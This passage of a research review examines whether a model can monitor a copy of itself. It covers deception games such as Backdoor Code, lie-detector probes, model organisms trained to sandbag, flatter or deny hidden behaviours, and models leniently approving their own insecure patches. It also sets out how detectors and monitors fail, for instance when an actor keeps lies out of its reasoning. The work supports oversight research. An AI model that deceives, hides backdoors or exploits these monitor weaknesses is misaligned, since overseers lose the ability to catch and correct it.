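Mafia also gives the detecting side advantages that a monitor usually lacks. Five villagers can question the culprit, confer and vote again the next day, whereas a monitor may have to judge a patch from a single reading. Engels and colleagues tested only this arrangement of players and warn that another could change the slopes. They suggest adding a second culprit, which could simulate collusion.

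Debate is closer to the monitor's situation because the judge reads a transcript and gives a verdict. Two debaters argue opposite sides of a question for three rounds. The judge does not see the article the question is based on, so it relies on what the debaters tell it. The questions came from four collections, 20 from each. More capable judges were right more often, but the debaters' capability made little difference to how hard they were to judge. The results were similar across all four collections.

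*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, 2024) found that stronger debaters made judges somewhat more accurate. This is good news for detection between equals, but it doesn't show that more capable models are no better at misleading a judge. The same model argues both sides of the debate, so a more persuasive case for the wrong answer meets a more persuasive case for the right one. The two improvements may cancel out, or the honest side may gain slightly more, as the judges' higher accuracy suggests. Unlike a debater, an actor that describes its own patch has no opponent to correct it.

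Judges' win rates ranged from about 40% to about 90% across the pairings, where random guessing would give 50%. Each collection had only 20 questions, so the result of any one pairing is imprecise: a judge with a true accuracy of 70% would often score 60% or 80%. A single model's win rate against its own copy is therefore weaker evidence about equally capable models than the fitted lines, which use data from every pairing.

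### Backdoors that do not work

Backdoor Code is the game most like the payment example. The deceiver edits a program so that it still passes a set of hidden tests but fails on one input that the deceiver specifies. The detector then reviews the code.

Deceivers' ratings started lower than detectors' but rose faster as models became more capable. Among the models tested, they were still lower, so the detector usually won when the two sides were equally capable. Across all pairings, detectors won between about half and about 90% of games. If both trends continued, deceivers' ratings would overtake detectors' at some higher level of ability, and a model above that level would deceive a copy of itself acting as detector more often than not.

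But the deceiver also loses, whatever the detector does, if its edit breaks the program or fails to plant a working backdoor. More capable models failed in this way less often, but their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the detector than those written by less capable models. Engels and colleagues conclude that the more capable models were not necessarily more subtle.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a reviewer misses half of all working backdoors, whichever model wrote them. A weak model produces a working backdoor in 20% of its attempts, so it wins 10% of its games. A stronger model produces one in 60% of its attempts, so it wins 30%. The weak model is then about 382 Elo points behind the reviewer, and the stronger one about 147. The stronger model is rated 235 points higher, even though the reviewer misses the same share of each model's working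 backdoors.

The example also shows that the detector's win rate can overstate its skill at catching backdoors. Against the stronger model, the reviewer wins 70% of its games but catches only half of the working backdoors. Developers care about the share of working backdoors caught, since a backdoor that does not work does little harm as a backdoor. Detectors won most games between equals in Backdoor Code, but some of those wins were probably due to the deceiver's poor coding. Detectors will lose this advantage as models become better programmers.

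What happens after that depends on how review and hiding improve. A reviewer has no influence over whether a backdoor works, so detectors' ratings presumably rose because they caught more of the working ones. If hiding did not improve at all, a more capable model would catch a larger share of the working backdoors written by an equally capable model, which is almost the opposite of what a reader might at first infer from deceiver ratings rising faster than detector ratings.

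But the evidence for this is thin. The comparison of working backdoors used only one reviewer, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Its deceivers also covered a fairly narrow range of ability, and many had trouble writing working backdoors. More capable models, which would find the coding easy, might put their spare effort into concealment.

### Why the 400-point figures are about something else

The headline results of Engels and colleagues concern a detector much less capable than the deceiver. They estimate that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate and 9.4% in the role-play game when the deceiver is 400 points ahead in general ability. Because of this gap, the low success rates are weak evidence about how well a detector would do against a deceiver of equal ability.

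The figures are for oversight that can take several steps. A trusted model checks a somewhat more capable one, which then counts as trusted and checks the next. The chain succeeds only if every check succeeds. Engels and colleagues picked the number of steps that gave the best chance of success.

Suppose, for simplicity, that both ratings rise by one point for each point of general ability, and that a detector leads a deceiver of equal ability by 400 points. The detector then wins 91% of games against an equal, but only 50% against a deceiver that is 400 points more capable. If that gap is split into two steps of 200 points, each check succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed about 58% of the time. Three steps give 56%, so two is best. The headline figure for this game would be 58%, well below the 91% win rate between equals.

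If equals were evenly matched instead, the best option would be a single step, with a 9% chance of success. This is close to the estimate for the role-play game, but equals may not be evenly matched there, because the real slopes are not both 1 and many combinations of slopes and heights give the same chance of success.

The figures for a 400-point gap are also extrapolations, since the least and most capable models in the study were 274 points apart. And in Debate, a judge would succeed about half the time by guessing.

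### What the ratings leave out

The deceivers in these games were prompted to deceive. Engels and colleagues would have preferred to train models to be adversarial, but they used many proprietary models, which they could not train. They note that prompting may understate what a truly adversarial model could do. A model that had practised deception over thousands of games might hide things in ways that a model improvising a lie does not.

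The detectors' prompts also helped them. The Mafia prompt included a warning to villagers that their opponents were very good at deception and an instruction to watch for it. More importantly, the villagers knew that exactly one player was the culprit, and the judge in Debate knew that the two debaters disagreed. They only had to decide who was deceiving or mistaken, whereas a monitor has to decide for every patch whether anything is wrong at all. Identifying which of two sides is wrong is closer to what AUROC measures than to what a monitor with a fixed threshold has to do.

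The measure of general ability is another weak point. Chatbot Arena scores depend on which answers people like, and some models may please people without being more capable. Engels and colleagues suspect this of a few models that did not fit the pattern in the counting game. If the scores are just noisy, both lines should look flatter than they really are, by about the same proportion, so the comparison between them would still hold. If the scores partly measure persuasiveness, the effect is harder to predict, because deceivers in Mafia rely heavily on persuasion.

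Elo ratings are also purely relative. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) makes this criticism of Werewolf Arena, an earlier benchmark in which models play Mafia against each other. If every model became twice as good at lying and at spotting lies, the ratings might not change. This matters little for who wins between equals, but we cannot infer from a model's high rating as a deceiver whether it could deceive a person.

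*Hidden in Plain Text* uses the same detector for people and models. A model reads transcripts of Mafia games, some played by people and some by models, and guesses the culprit in each. If it does worse on the models' games, the models were harder to detect than the people. Earlier work had found that a language model could identify the culprit in human games more often than chance. The method suits the study of monitors because the detector sees only text and cannot ask questions. It tests equals only if the detector is as capable as the players.

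### Whether the slopes hold for later models

All 14 models date from early 2025 or before, and much more capable ones have appeared since. A straight line fitted across 274 points of ability is a weak basis for predictions about these newer models, particularly if ratings level off as they did in the counting game.

*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025), a later study, gives reason to doubt that detection closely follows general ability. It used a small version of Mafia and scored ten models separately on deceiving, detecting and disclosing information. Grok 3 Mini, a light and inexpensive model, was the best detector, with 85.7% accuracy, and did significantly better than Claude Opus 4.1, a far more advanced system. Claude Sonnet 4, also a leading model when the study appeared, came last with 50.6%, about what random voting would achieve.

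If both faced equally difficult opponents, the difference between 85.7% and 50.6% is about 300 Elo points. Larger models had no consistent advantage in any of the three roles, and the models were strongly specialised. GPT-5 Mini, another light model, was the best at disclosing.

These results do not directly contradict the upward slopes, because a line can rise across a set of models even if some of them are far from it. Size is also not the same as ability, since a small model with good training in reasoning may be better than a larger one at the deduction that Mafia requires. The rules and scoring also differ. But these results do make it risky to predict a particular model's performance from a fitted line.

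They also suggest that some detection failures have little to do with ability. Claude Sonnet 4 could presumably follow a short conversation about who was lying, so it may have been too trusting or given too much weight to a confident manner. If so, better prompting or training might help it more than greater general ability would. The same model might do much better at reviewing code, where a confident manner should matter less.

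It is still unclear whether the slopes hold for the models of 2026. The direction of the slopes in Mafia and Debate gives some reason to expect that detectors will keep up with deceivers of equal ability, and the result in Backdoor Code is less worrying than its slope suggests. But individual models seem to differ enough that a developer who wants to know whether a model can catch its own copy should test the model against that copy, on the kind of work the monitor will review.

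## Tests of lie detectors on language models

A monitor is usually not told whether anyone is deceiving it, unlike the detectors in these games. Tests of lie detectors come closer to this situation. Researchers collect statements from a model, label each one honest or a lie, and measure how well a detector recovers the labels. Some detectors read only text, as another model would, while others use internal numbers from the tested model that a peer would not normally see.

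*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) is one of the broadest comparisons of lie detectors so far. The researchers, who work at the British government's AI Security Institute, tested four detectors, first on models told to lie and then on models trained to lie.

### How the four detectors work

Suppose an actor knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia but tells a user that it is Sydney.

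One way to detect a lie is to have another model judge the conversation. Cooney and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro the whole exchange, including the actor's chain of thought, but removed the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, so that the judge could not see an order to lie. The judge had to work out what the actor appeared to believe and whether the actor's answer contradicted that belief. It then rated its confidence that the actor had lied from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counted as a lie. If the actor is asked for Australia's capital and its reasoning mentions Canberra before it answers Sydney, the lie is easy to detect. If there is no reasoning, the judge has to guess whether the actor was lying or mistaken.

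*How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a lie detector that ignores the content of the suspected lie. Instead, it asks the model 48 yes-or-no questions about other things, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia, and records the replies. Some of the questions concern lying, some are factual and some are ambiguous or nonsensical. The detector asks each one directly after the suspected lie, with the other questions removed from the conversation. A logistic regression, a simple formula that gives each reply a weight, turns the replies into a probability that the original statement was a lie. It learns the weights from known lies and honest answers.

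The method usually works better with the actor's probabilities of answering yes or no than with the answers themselves. If a lie raises the chance of a yes from 10% to 30%, the actor will still usually answer no, but the probabilities will show the change. Cooney and colleagues used the probabilities, with 50 questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues are unsure why the method works, but they found that the detector's score closely tracked how likely the model was to lie in its next answers, so the detector may partly pick up a disposition to keep lying.

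The other two detectors are probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, which are the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. The Apollo probe, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025, is trained on short factual statements, each presented once after a prompt to be honest and once after a prompt to deceive. Training cuts off the last five words of each statement, records activations at one layer for the last five remaining tokens (words or parts of words), and fits a classifier to tell the two cases apart. Because the statements are the same in both cases, the classifier can use only differences caused by the prompt. To judge the answer about Sydney, the probe scores every token in it and averages the scores.

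Cooney and colleagues designed the Did-You-Lie probe. They asked a model which country a famous city is in, and told it to answer honestly, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. They kept only questions that the model could answer correctly under a neutral prompt. Next they asked the model whether it had lied in its last message, and trained the probe on the model's activations at its yes or no reply. Because the model confesses to some lies and denies others, the probe can't identify lies from the reply alone. They hoped the question would make the model's internal record of having lied easier to read.

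The judge had no training on the actors. Cooney and colleagues trained the other three detectors separately for each actor and set each threshold to flag 1% of ordinary answers to everyday requests.

### Models told to lie

In the first round of tests, 31 open models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion weights answered trivia questions. Each question came once with a prompt that encouraged honesty and once with a prompt that encouraged lying, by direct instruction, role-play or pressure. There were 64 prompts of each kind, and half of the lying prompts also told the model to stand by its lie if challenged. Cooney and colleagues again kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt.

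All four detectors did better on more capable actors. Cooney and colleagues measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from several benchmarks. Its Spearman rank correlation with balanced accuracy ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, depending on the detector. The table shows balanced accuracy for six of the actors.

| Actor | Capability score | Judge | Apollo probe | Did-You-Lie probe | Unrelated questions |
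|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| GLM-5.1 | 51 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 42 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 27 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

This trend is mildly encouraging, since one might expect more capable models to be better liars, but it is uneven. The judge also probably scored low on Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 more because they write no separate reasoning for it to read than because they are less capable. The actors that did write reasoning were not told to keep their lies out of it, and a capable model that tried to do so might be much harder to catch.

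The trend also does not show what happens when the actor and the judge improve together, because the judge was always GPT-5.5 Pro. The actors scored between 9 and 54 on the index. Cooney and colleagues give no score for GPT-5.5 Pro, but it was one of OpenAI's strongest models at the time and presumably more capable than nearly all the actors. A judge no more capable than the actor might have done worse, though recognising a plain admission takes little ability.

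### Models trained to lie

To study lies that did not depend on a prompt, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 model organisms from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which score 42 and 46 on the index. Between them, the organisms have seven hidden behaviours. Some assume the user is a woman, and some assume the user is a man. Others deliberately fail mathematics questions in English, invent citations in answers about AI safety, promote themselves, flatter researchers from the AI company Anthropic, or steer users away from things that harm animals. All deny the behaviour when asked about it.

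To make an organism, the researchers wrote a prompt describing the behaviour and collected the base model's answers to about 2,000 questions under that prompt, mixed with ordinary trivia. After GPT-5.5 made small corrections, they trained the model to give the corrected answers without the prompt. To test each organism, they asked about its secret and, as a control, about things it had no reason to lie about. For example, they also asked an organism that assumed the user was a woman whether it knew the user's age.

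The three detectors that do not read reasoning did far worse than on prompted lies from the same base models. Their median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUROC, told to lie | AUROC, trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
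| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge did best, with 0.82. It had scored 0.97 and 0.95 on the two base models when their prompts told them to lie.

Part of the drop comes from the thresholds. The Apollo probe still had an AUROC of 0.75, but with a threshold taken from ordinary answers, its classifications were hardly better than chance. To find a better threshold, a developer would probably need labelled examples of the kind of lie the detector is meant to catch. Pacchiardi and colleagues had already found that a single threshold worked for many of their tests, but that some needed a different one.

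To find out whether the training or the kind of lie was responsible, Cooney and colleagues repeated the test on an untrained Qwen 3.5 27B, using the prompts about the user's gender. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions again scored about 0.50, so they failed to detect this kind of lie even when a prompt produced it. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that the training had weakened it.

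The unrelated questions may have failed partly because that method detects a general disposition to lie, and a model with one secret has no reason to lie about other topics. This can't fully explain the failure, because the original detector had an AUROC of 0.98 on models told to lie about only one topic. Its AUROC was lower, at 0.76, on models that lied to reach a goal in a role-play, such as selling a dog from an unhealthy breed.

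### Why the judge's score is partly an artefact

Cooney and colleagues needed evidence that their organisms were lying, so they discarded answers whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. The prompts behind the training data also told the model to think explicitly about its secret. An organism would therefore write in its reasoning that it knew the user was a woman and should deny it, where the judge could read it. Discarding answers without such reasoning favours any detector that reads reasoning.

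Keeping only the lies that a model organism admits in its reasoning can raise a judge's measured success rate without any improvement in the judge. Suppose the organism tells 100 lies and admits 60 of them. A judge that catches 90% of the admitted lies and 10% of the rest catches 58 in all, a success rate of 58%. If the researchers keep only the admitted lies, the rate rises to 90%.

The 0.82 therefore applies to lies by actors that state their secrets in their reasoning. Such actors exist, and the result is useful for monitoring them. It is a poor guide to an actor that can lie without writing down what it believes, or that has learned to keep its plans out of its reasoning. The selection does not explain the other detectors' poor results, because beliefs this explicit should, if anything, have been easier for them to find too.

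### How to prove that a model is lying

The researchers had a good reason to select answers this way. A model trained to say that the sky is green may come to believe it, or may say it by reflex without believing anything in particular. It isn't lying in either case, so a detector is right not to flag it. To show that the statement is a lie, researchers have to show that the model believes otherwise, which is itself a kind of lie detection. They can therefore only build test cases from lies that at least one method already exposes. The lies that worry people most may be ones that no existing method exposes.

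Many earlier tests did not establish what the model believed. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of model organisms and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. Confessions are also unreliable evidence, since the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B confessed on up to 20% of questions to hidden behaviours it did not have.

Cooney and colleagues tested their own organisms on tasks where the hidden belief matters but nobody asks about it. For instance, a translation into French may require a masculine or feminine form for the speaker. Organisms with a belief about the user's gender acted on it in 60% of such cases when based on Qwen 3.5 and 78% when based on Qwen 3.6, compared with 49% for an earlier organism of this type. The organisms that fail mathematics questions reasoned about failing on 94% of new questions, including problems disguised as interview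 puzzles. This is decent evidence that training instilled more than a set of memorised denials, although the reasoning was also part of the training and may not reflect what the model computes.

A related problem with prompting a model to lie is that the prompt can change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and had great difficulty getting it to admit otherwise. They think the prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case its claim to be Qwen was honest. By contrast, when Gemini played a character in a scenario from the MASK benchmark, asking it to stop role-playing was almost always enough to get it to admit the truth.

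Reading the chain of thought settles some of these cases. But Smith and colleagues point out that researchers who take all their labels from it will label deception as honest whenever the model doesn't mention it there. A detector could then get a perfect score while catching only the lies that a model reveals in its chain of thought.

### Liars' Bench

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) tests detectors on many kinds of lie. In some settings, the system prompt instructs the model to deceive. In others, a model denies knowing something because the user has stated a harmful purpose, or picks a different multiple-choice answer from the one it would normally give. In a "convincing game", a model claims the opposite of how it usually describes itself. Apollo-type probes and the unrelated-questions method both scored near chance in many of these settings. Detectors were especially likely to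 fail when the transcript alone did not reveal the lie.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) show in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that a detector can generalise badly from one kind of lie to another. They trained small classifiers on the benchmark's ordered lies, using activations from four open models. The classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.99 on fresh examples of ordered lies and 0.67 on the other kinds. On multiple-choice answers to users with a harmful purpose, they performed at about chance for two of the models.

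Some of the low scores in that last setting may be due to wrong labels in the benchmark, which limit how well any detector can score. Cooney and colleagues checked the labels for Llama 3.3 70B using a model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Its judgments differed from 34% of the labels on supposed lies and 13% of those on honest answers. The questions came from an older collection, and the same kind of check flagged about 30% of the questions in that collection as having a wrong, ambiguous or missing correct answer. The checking model makes mistakes too, but the researchers' own spot checks suggested a similarly high error rate.

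An early version of this setting had another flaw. Smith and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B often chose the wrong letter and then told the user it had done so to disrupt the plan. This explanation broke the rule to reply with a single letter, and it meant that the model was hardly deceiving the user.

### Detectors with near-perfect scores

Very high scores have also tended to shrink when other researchers checked them. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the Apollo probe caught at least 96% of lies with a false alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent discrepancy between the published code and the described method. The method averages the scores within each answer and sets a threshold that 1% of ordinary answers exceed, but the code pooled the tokens from all the answers and set a threshold that 1% of tokens exceeded. With the threshold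 set as described, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies in a role-play test. The correction changes only the threshold, so it does not affect the probe's AUROC, which *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives as 0.96 to 0.999 in the original tests.

A probe can also rank statements well by picking up differences between their prompts rather than detecting lies. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. To rule this out, they placed the character's false answer and the ordinary assistant's true answer after the same character prompt. On Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC of a probe trained by the Apollo method fell from 0.86 to 0.44, and that of the Did-You-Lie probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33. A score below 0.5 means that the probe usually gave the true answer a higher deception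 score than the false one.

Whether a model is lying when it plays a flat-earther is debatable, but von Klinski and colleagues count any statement that contradicts what the assistant would say by default as a lie. Another of their tests avoids this difficulty. The model is told to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the test compares a probe's scores for a correct answer in round brackets and a wrong answer in square ones. All but one of the earlier probes tended to rate the wrong but obedient answer as more truthful, and the exception was a probe whose scores were reversed on several other tests. The Apollo training data may encourage this mistake, since a model that makes a true statement after being ordered to deceive is also disobeying.

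The probes seem to fail more because of their training data than because of the activations. When von Klinski and colleagues added training examples in which the model was told to give wrong answers, their own probe scored 0.98 on the character test. Similarly, *The Truth Was Never Gone* reports that probes trained only on cases where a model complied had an average AUROC of 0.376 elsewhere. Probes trained on both compliant and deceptive cases could separate true from false perfectly in a setting where the narrower probes scored near zero. But developers can't be sure they have included every kind of case that matters. On a newer model, Gemma 4, the Did-You-Lie probe passed all the tests for such confusions but still scored 0.17 on the character test.

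The boldest claims come from Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, who proposes a measure that needs no labelled lies. The activations at one layer form a table with one row for each token. A standard mathematical method breaks this table down into separate directions of variation and gives each a size, σ. Residual rank is the share of the total that remains after removing the eight largest:

residual rank = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (sum of all σ)

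Nyoma proposes that a model that lies while knowing the truth is holding conflicting information, which takes more directions to represent. He paired an honest answer with a lie on the same question and guessed that the answer with the higher residual rank, averaged over layers, was the lie. The guess was right in all 18 pairs for a small Qwen model, all 40 for a larger one and all 34 for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini.

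However, the prompts asking for lies were longer, and length alone raises the residual rank. A table with eight rows has at most eight directions, so its residual rank is zero. If all the directions were the same size, 10 tokens would give 1 − 8/10 = 0.2 and 40 tokens would give 1 − 8/40 = 0.8, whether or not the model was lying.

Nyoma tried to correct for the difference in prompt length by padding the honest prompts to match the lying ones. On the small Qwen model, the lie still had the higher value in all 20 pairs, although the average lie-to-honest ratio fell from 1.49 to 1.33. But the padding was just "Note:" repeated, which presumably adds much less variety than ordinary text of the same length. In a related test, a probe trained on Qwen detected lies in Phi-3 with an AUROC of 0.96 before padding and nearly zero after it, a result Nyoma leaves unresolved.

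A bluffing game gives somewhat better evidence. The truthful and lying prompts were nearly equal in length, the models made up their own lies, and the measure still identified the lie in all 35 pairs. However, the models had at most 7 billion weights and lied because the game required it. Identifying the lie in a pair is also easier than deciding whether a single statement is a lie.

### When lies are rare

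If lies are as rare as the bad patches in the earlier example, most of the statements a detector flags will be honest, even if its balanced accuracy really is 0.82. Suppose it catches 82% of lies and flags 18% of honest statements. Out of 1,000 statements that include 10 lies, it catches about 8 lies and raises about 178 false alarms (0.18 × 990), so only about one in 23 flagged statements is a lie.

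If the corrected figures for the Apollo probe also applied in use, it would catch about 7 of the 10 lies and raise about 10 false alarms, so two in five of its flags would be correct. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.86, not much higher than 0.82. When lies are rare, a low false alarm rate matters far more than catching a few extra lies, but balanced accuracy doesn't reflect this.

A second check could also reduce false alarms. If another detector with the same rates examined everything the first one flagged, and the two made mistakes independently, about 7 lies and 32 honest statements would remain flagged. Two copies of the same monitor probably would not make independent mistakes.

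How reliable a detector must be depends on its use. Cooney and colleagues think that moderately reliable detectors could still be useful in an audit, where other evidence can confirm or dismiss a suspicion. They think current methods are far from being able to show with 95% confidence that a model does not believe it has some hidden goal.

### What a monitor loses by reading only text

A developer that runs the actor can record its activations and read its reasoning, while a peer that receives only the final statement can do neither. Goyal and colleagues measured how much access to activations helps to detect lies the actor was told to tell. With only the question and the reply, their classifiers had an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on the actor. Adding activations from the layer closest to the output raised this by 0.13 on average, and each earlier layer added 0.01 or less. With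 that one layer, 100 training examples were enough to reach 0.92, slightly better than 3,000 examples without it.

A language model would probably extract more information from the text than these classifiers, which used little more than word counts. But even a very capable reader cannot recognise lies that leave no trace in the text, such as the denials of a hidden goal that Hollinsworth and colleagues studied.

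Activations give a less reliable advantage when the lies are unfamiliar. On the multiple-choice answers to users with a harmful purpose, the classifiers did best with a summary of the actor's output probabilities and slightly worse when also given activations. An overseer with full access to the actor but no good examples of the kind of lie it tells may therefore detect that lie little better than an overseer who can only read text.

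Access to reasoning seems to matter more, at least while models write their reasoning openly. In tests by Cooney and colleagues, GPT-5.5 Pro, acting as the judge, had a balanced accuracy of only 0.52 to 0.60 on the four actors that write no separate chain of thought, but at least 0.74 on all the others, and usually above 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 4B have the same capability score of 14, but the judge scored 0.53 on Llama and 0.85 on Qwen, whose reasoning it could read. The comparison is rough, because the models differ in other ways and the judge needed to be nearly certain before its grade counted. Still, if one of the strongest models available did little better than chance without the reasoning, a weaker monitor is unlikely to do much better on the same lies.

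If training gave the actor a secret, a copy of the actor might recognise a false denial that other readers of the text would miss, because the copy has the same secret. But that training also taught the copy to deny the secret, and none of these experiments tested whether a model can detect lies told by a copy of itself.

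## Models judging their own work without intent to deceive

A copy of the actor can approve bad work even when neither instance is lying. The actor may have made an ordinary mistake, or followed a malicious instruction hidden in a file, and still describe its patch in good faith. Whether the copy catches the fault depends on how the developer presents the patch and how closely the copy's judgement resembles the actor's.

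### The same action in different conversations

Khullar and colleagues measured the effect of presentation on ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In most of their tests, a model wrote a patch or took some other action and then rated it for correctness or risk. They presented the action in three ways:

- In a new conversation, the action appears in a message from the user.
- As a previous turn, it appears as the model's own earlier message, and the user asks for a rating as a follow-up.
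- In the same turn, the model acts and rates the action in a single reply.

To check ratings of correctness, they used SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems with tests that a working patch should pass. They chose problems a weaker model had failed to solve so that plausible but wrong patches would be common. In a new conversation, the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones with an AUROC of 0.99. This fell to 0.92 when the patch came from a previous turn and to 0.89 when it came from the same turn. An AUROC of 0.99 means that a monitor rates a faulty patch above a working one in about 1 pair in 100, compared with about 11 in 100 at 0.89. The two became harder to separate because ratings rose more for faulty patches than for working ones.

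The effect on security decisions could be larger. Khullar and colleagues planted comments in code that led models to write insecure patches, then asked the models whether to approve them. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve a patch when it appeared as their own work. In a simulated company, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

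Khullar and colleagues found that letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason longer before rating the risk of code did not consistently change the bias. Stating who wrote the code also made little difference. In a new conversation, a model's average rating of insecure patches usually moved by no more than half a point out of ten, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. The bias seems to depend on where the action appears in the conversation rather than on stated authorship.

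It is unclear why the place in the conversation matters so much. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can distinguish intended outputs from unintended ones by comparing the text with their own earlier internal activity. A model rating its previous turn could do the same, and might rate text more leniently when it matches what the model intended to write. For a patch in a user's message, the model would have no earlier intention to compare. This explanation would fit the results, but nobody has shown that it accounts for the leniency.

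### Why tests on other models' work mislead

The bias is much weaker, and often absent, when another model wrote the patch, even if the conversation presents the patch as the monitor's own. On fixed examples of this kind, the previous-turn and same-turn formats both had an AUROC of 0.99. A developer who tested only on such examples would see no reason to avoid a follow-up question, which is simpler to build and takes less compute because the model has already processed the conversation. In use, the monitor would rate its own patches and do worse than it did in the test.

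Suppose faulty patches in the test score about 3 out of 10, so the developer rejects anything below 5. If the monitor gives its own faulty patches about 6, it will approve most of them. The developer could have discovered this only by having the monitor rate patches it had written.

Khullar and colleagues give inconsistent accounts of which model did the rating in this comparison. In one account, GPT-5 rated its own patches and Claude Sonnet 4 rated the same patches. If so, part of the difference could come from differences between the two raters. Their wider comparison avoids this problem by measuring how much each model's ratings of patches by each model change with the format. The increases were concentrated in cases where models rated their own patches.

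The bias can persist even when models rate examples that none of them produced. In a set of such computer-use scenarios, including phishing emails, presenting the action as the model's own still shifted the ratings. The effect was smaller and less consistent in question answering. All the tasks were fairly simple, and the effect in long sessions with many steps is still unknown.

The AUROC of 0.99 came from models rating their own patches in a new conversation, as the second instance does in the payment example. Sharing the author's weights therefore did not by itself make a model a poor monitor. The figure is surprisingly high given that the models had just written the faulty patches. Most of the other settings had no objective record of which actions were good, so it is hard to say how far the result generalises. Even in a new conversation, the copy could still recognise the actor's style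 or find it more convincing.

### Whether a copy recognises its own text

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked models to identify their own summaries of news articles. GPT-4 was 73.5% accurate at distinguishing its summaries from those written by two other models and by people. But when shown one summary at a time, it was strongly biased against identifying any of them as its own, including those it had written.

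Later tests gave conflicting results. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked ten models which of the ten had written a text, and all did little better than chance. Most of the models rarely claimed a text as their own. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, attribute much of the disagreement to test design. They tried several designs on up to 21 models. Models recognized their own writing better when they chose between two texts than when they judged one, and better when the texts appeared in a user's message than when they appeared as the model's earlier replies. Accuracy also varied with the subject of the text.

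Much of the apparent self-recognition came from the models' tendency to claim whichever text they judged better as their own. They were often right when the other text came from a much weaker model, but did worse than chance when it came from a stronger one. If researchers tested only against much weaker models, a model that always claimed the better text would appear very good at recognising its own writing.

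This explanation is incomplete. St. Amand and colleagues estimated how well each model would distinguish its own text from that of a model with the same Chatbot Arena score. When a single text appeared in a user's message, which is close to a monitor's situation, the estimate was above chance for 19 of 23 model configurations. When a single text was presented as the model's earlier reply, every estimate was within five percentage points of chance. Yet this setup resembles the previous-turn format in which Khullar and colleagues found strong bias. The two studies used different tasks and mostly different models, but they suggest that a model can favour its own earlier action without being able to identify it as its own.

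A model can also have internal evidence of who wrote a text without ever mentioning it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured how uncertain models were about each next token while they read a text. Each of five models was less uncertain when reading its own text than when reading any other model's. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion weights and largest in those with about 70 billion. If the trend continues, a monitor built from a leading model will have better internal evidence that it is reading a copy's work, but it may not use that evidence.

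### Whether recognition leads to preference

Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models prefer their own text because they recognise it. When they trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, 500 examples were enough for over 90% accuracy. The models' preference for their own summaries rose roughly in line with their ability to recognise them, but the researchers could not prove that recognition caused the preference.

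St. Amand and colleagues trained GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model from OpenAI, to recognise another model's text as its own. After this training, it ranked that model's answers 1.14 places higher on average when it acted as a judge. This suggests that a model can favour whatever text it has learned to treat as its own. But the effect depended on the form of the training, and when they trained Llama 3.1 8B to recognise its own text, its preference for its own answers usually fell.

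Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer an explanation of self-preference that doesn't require a model to recognise its own text. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model, and a model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model. Most of the models they tested favoured low-perplexity text more than people did, whether or not the model had written it. If this is right, a copy of the actor would favour the actor's patch because the code is familiar, and would also favour a patch in the same style from another source.

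Wataoka and colleagues found the strongest self-preference in GPT-4. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. The researchers measured bias as the difference between these rates, which is 0.52. They could not test whether perplexity explained GPT-4's bias because OpenAI did not provide the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity.

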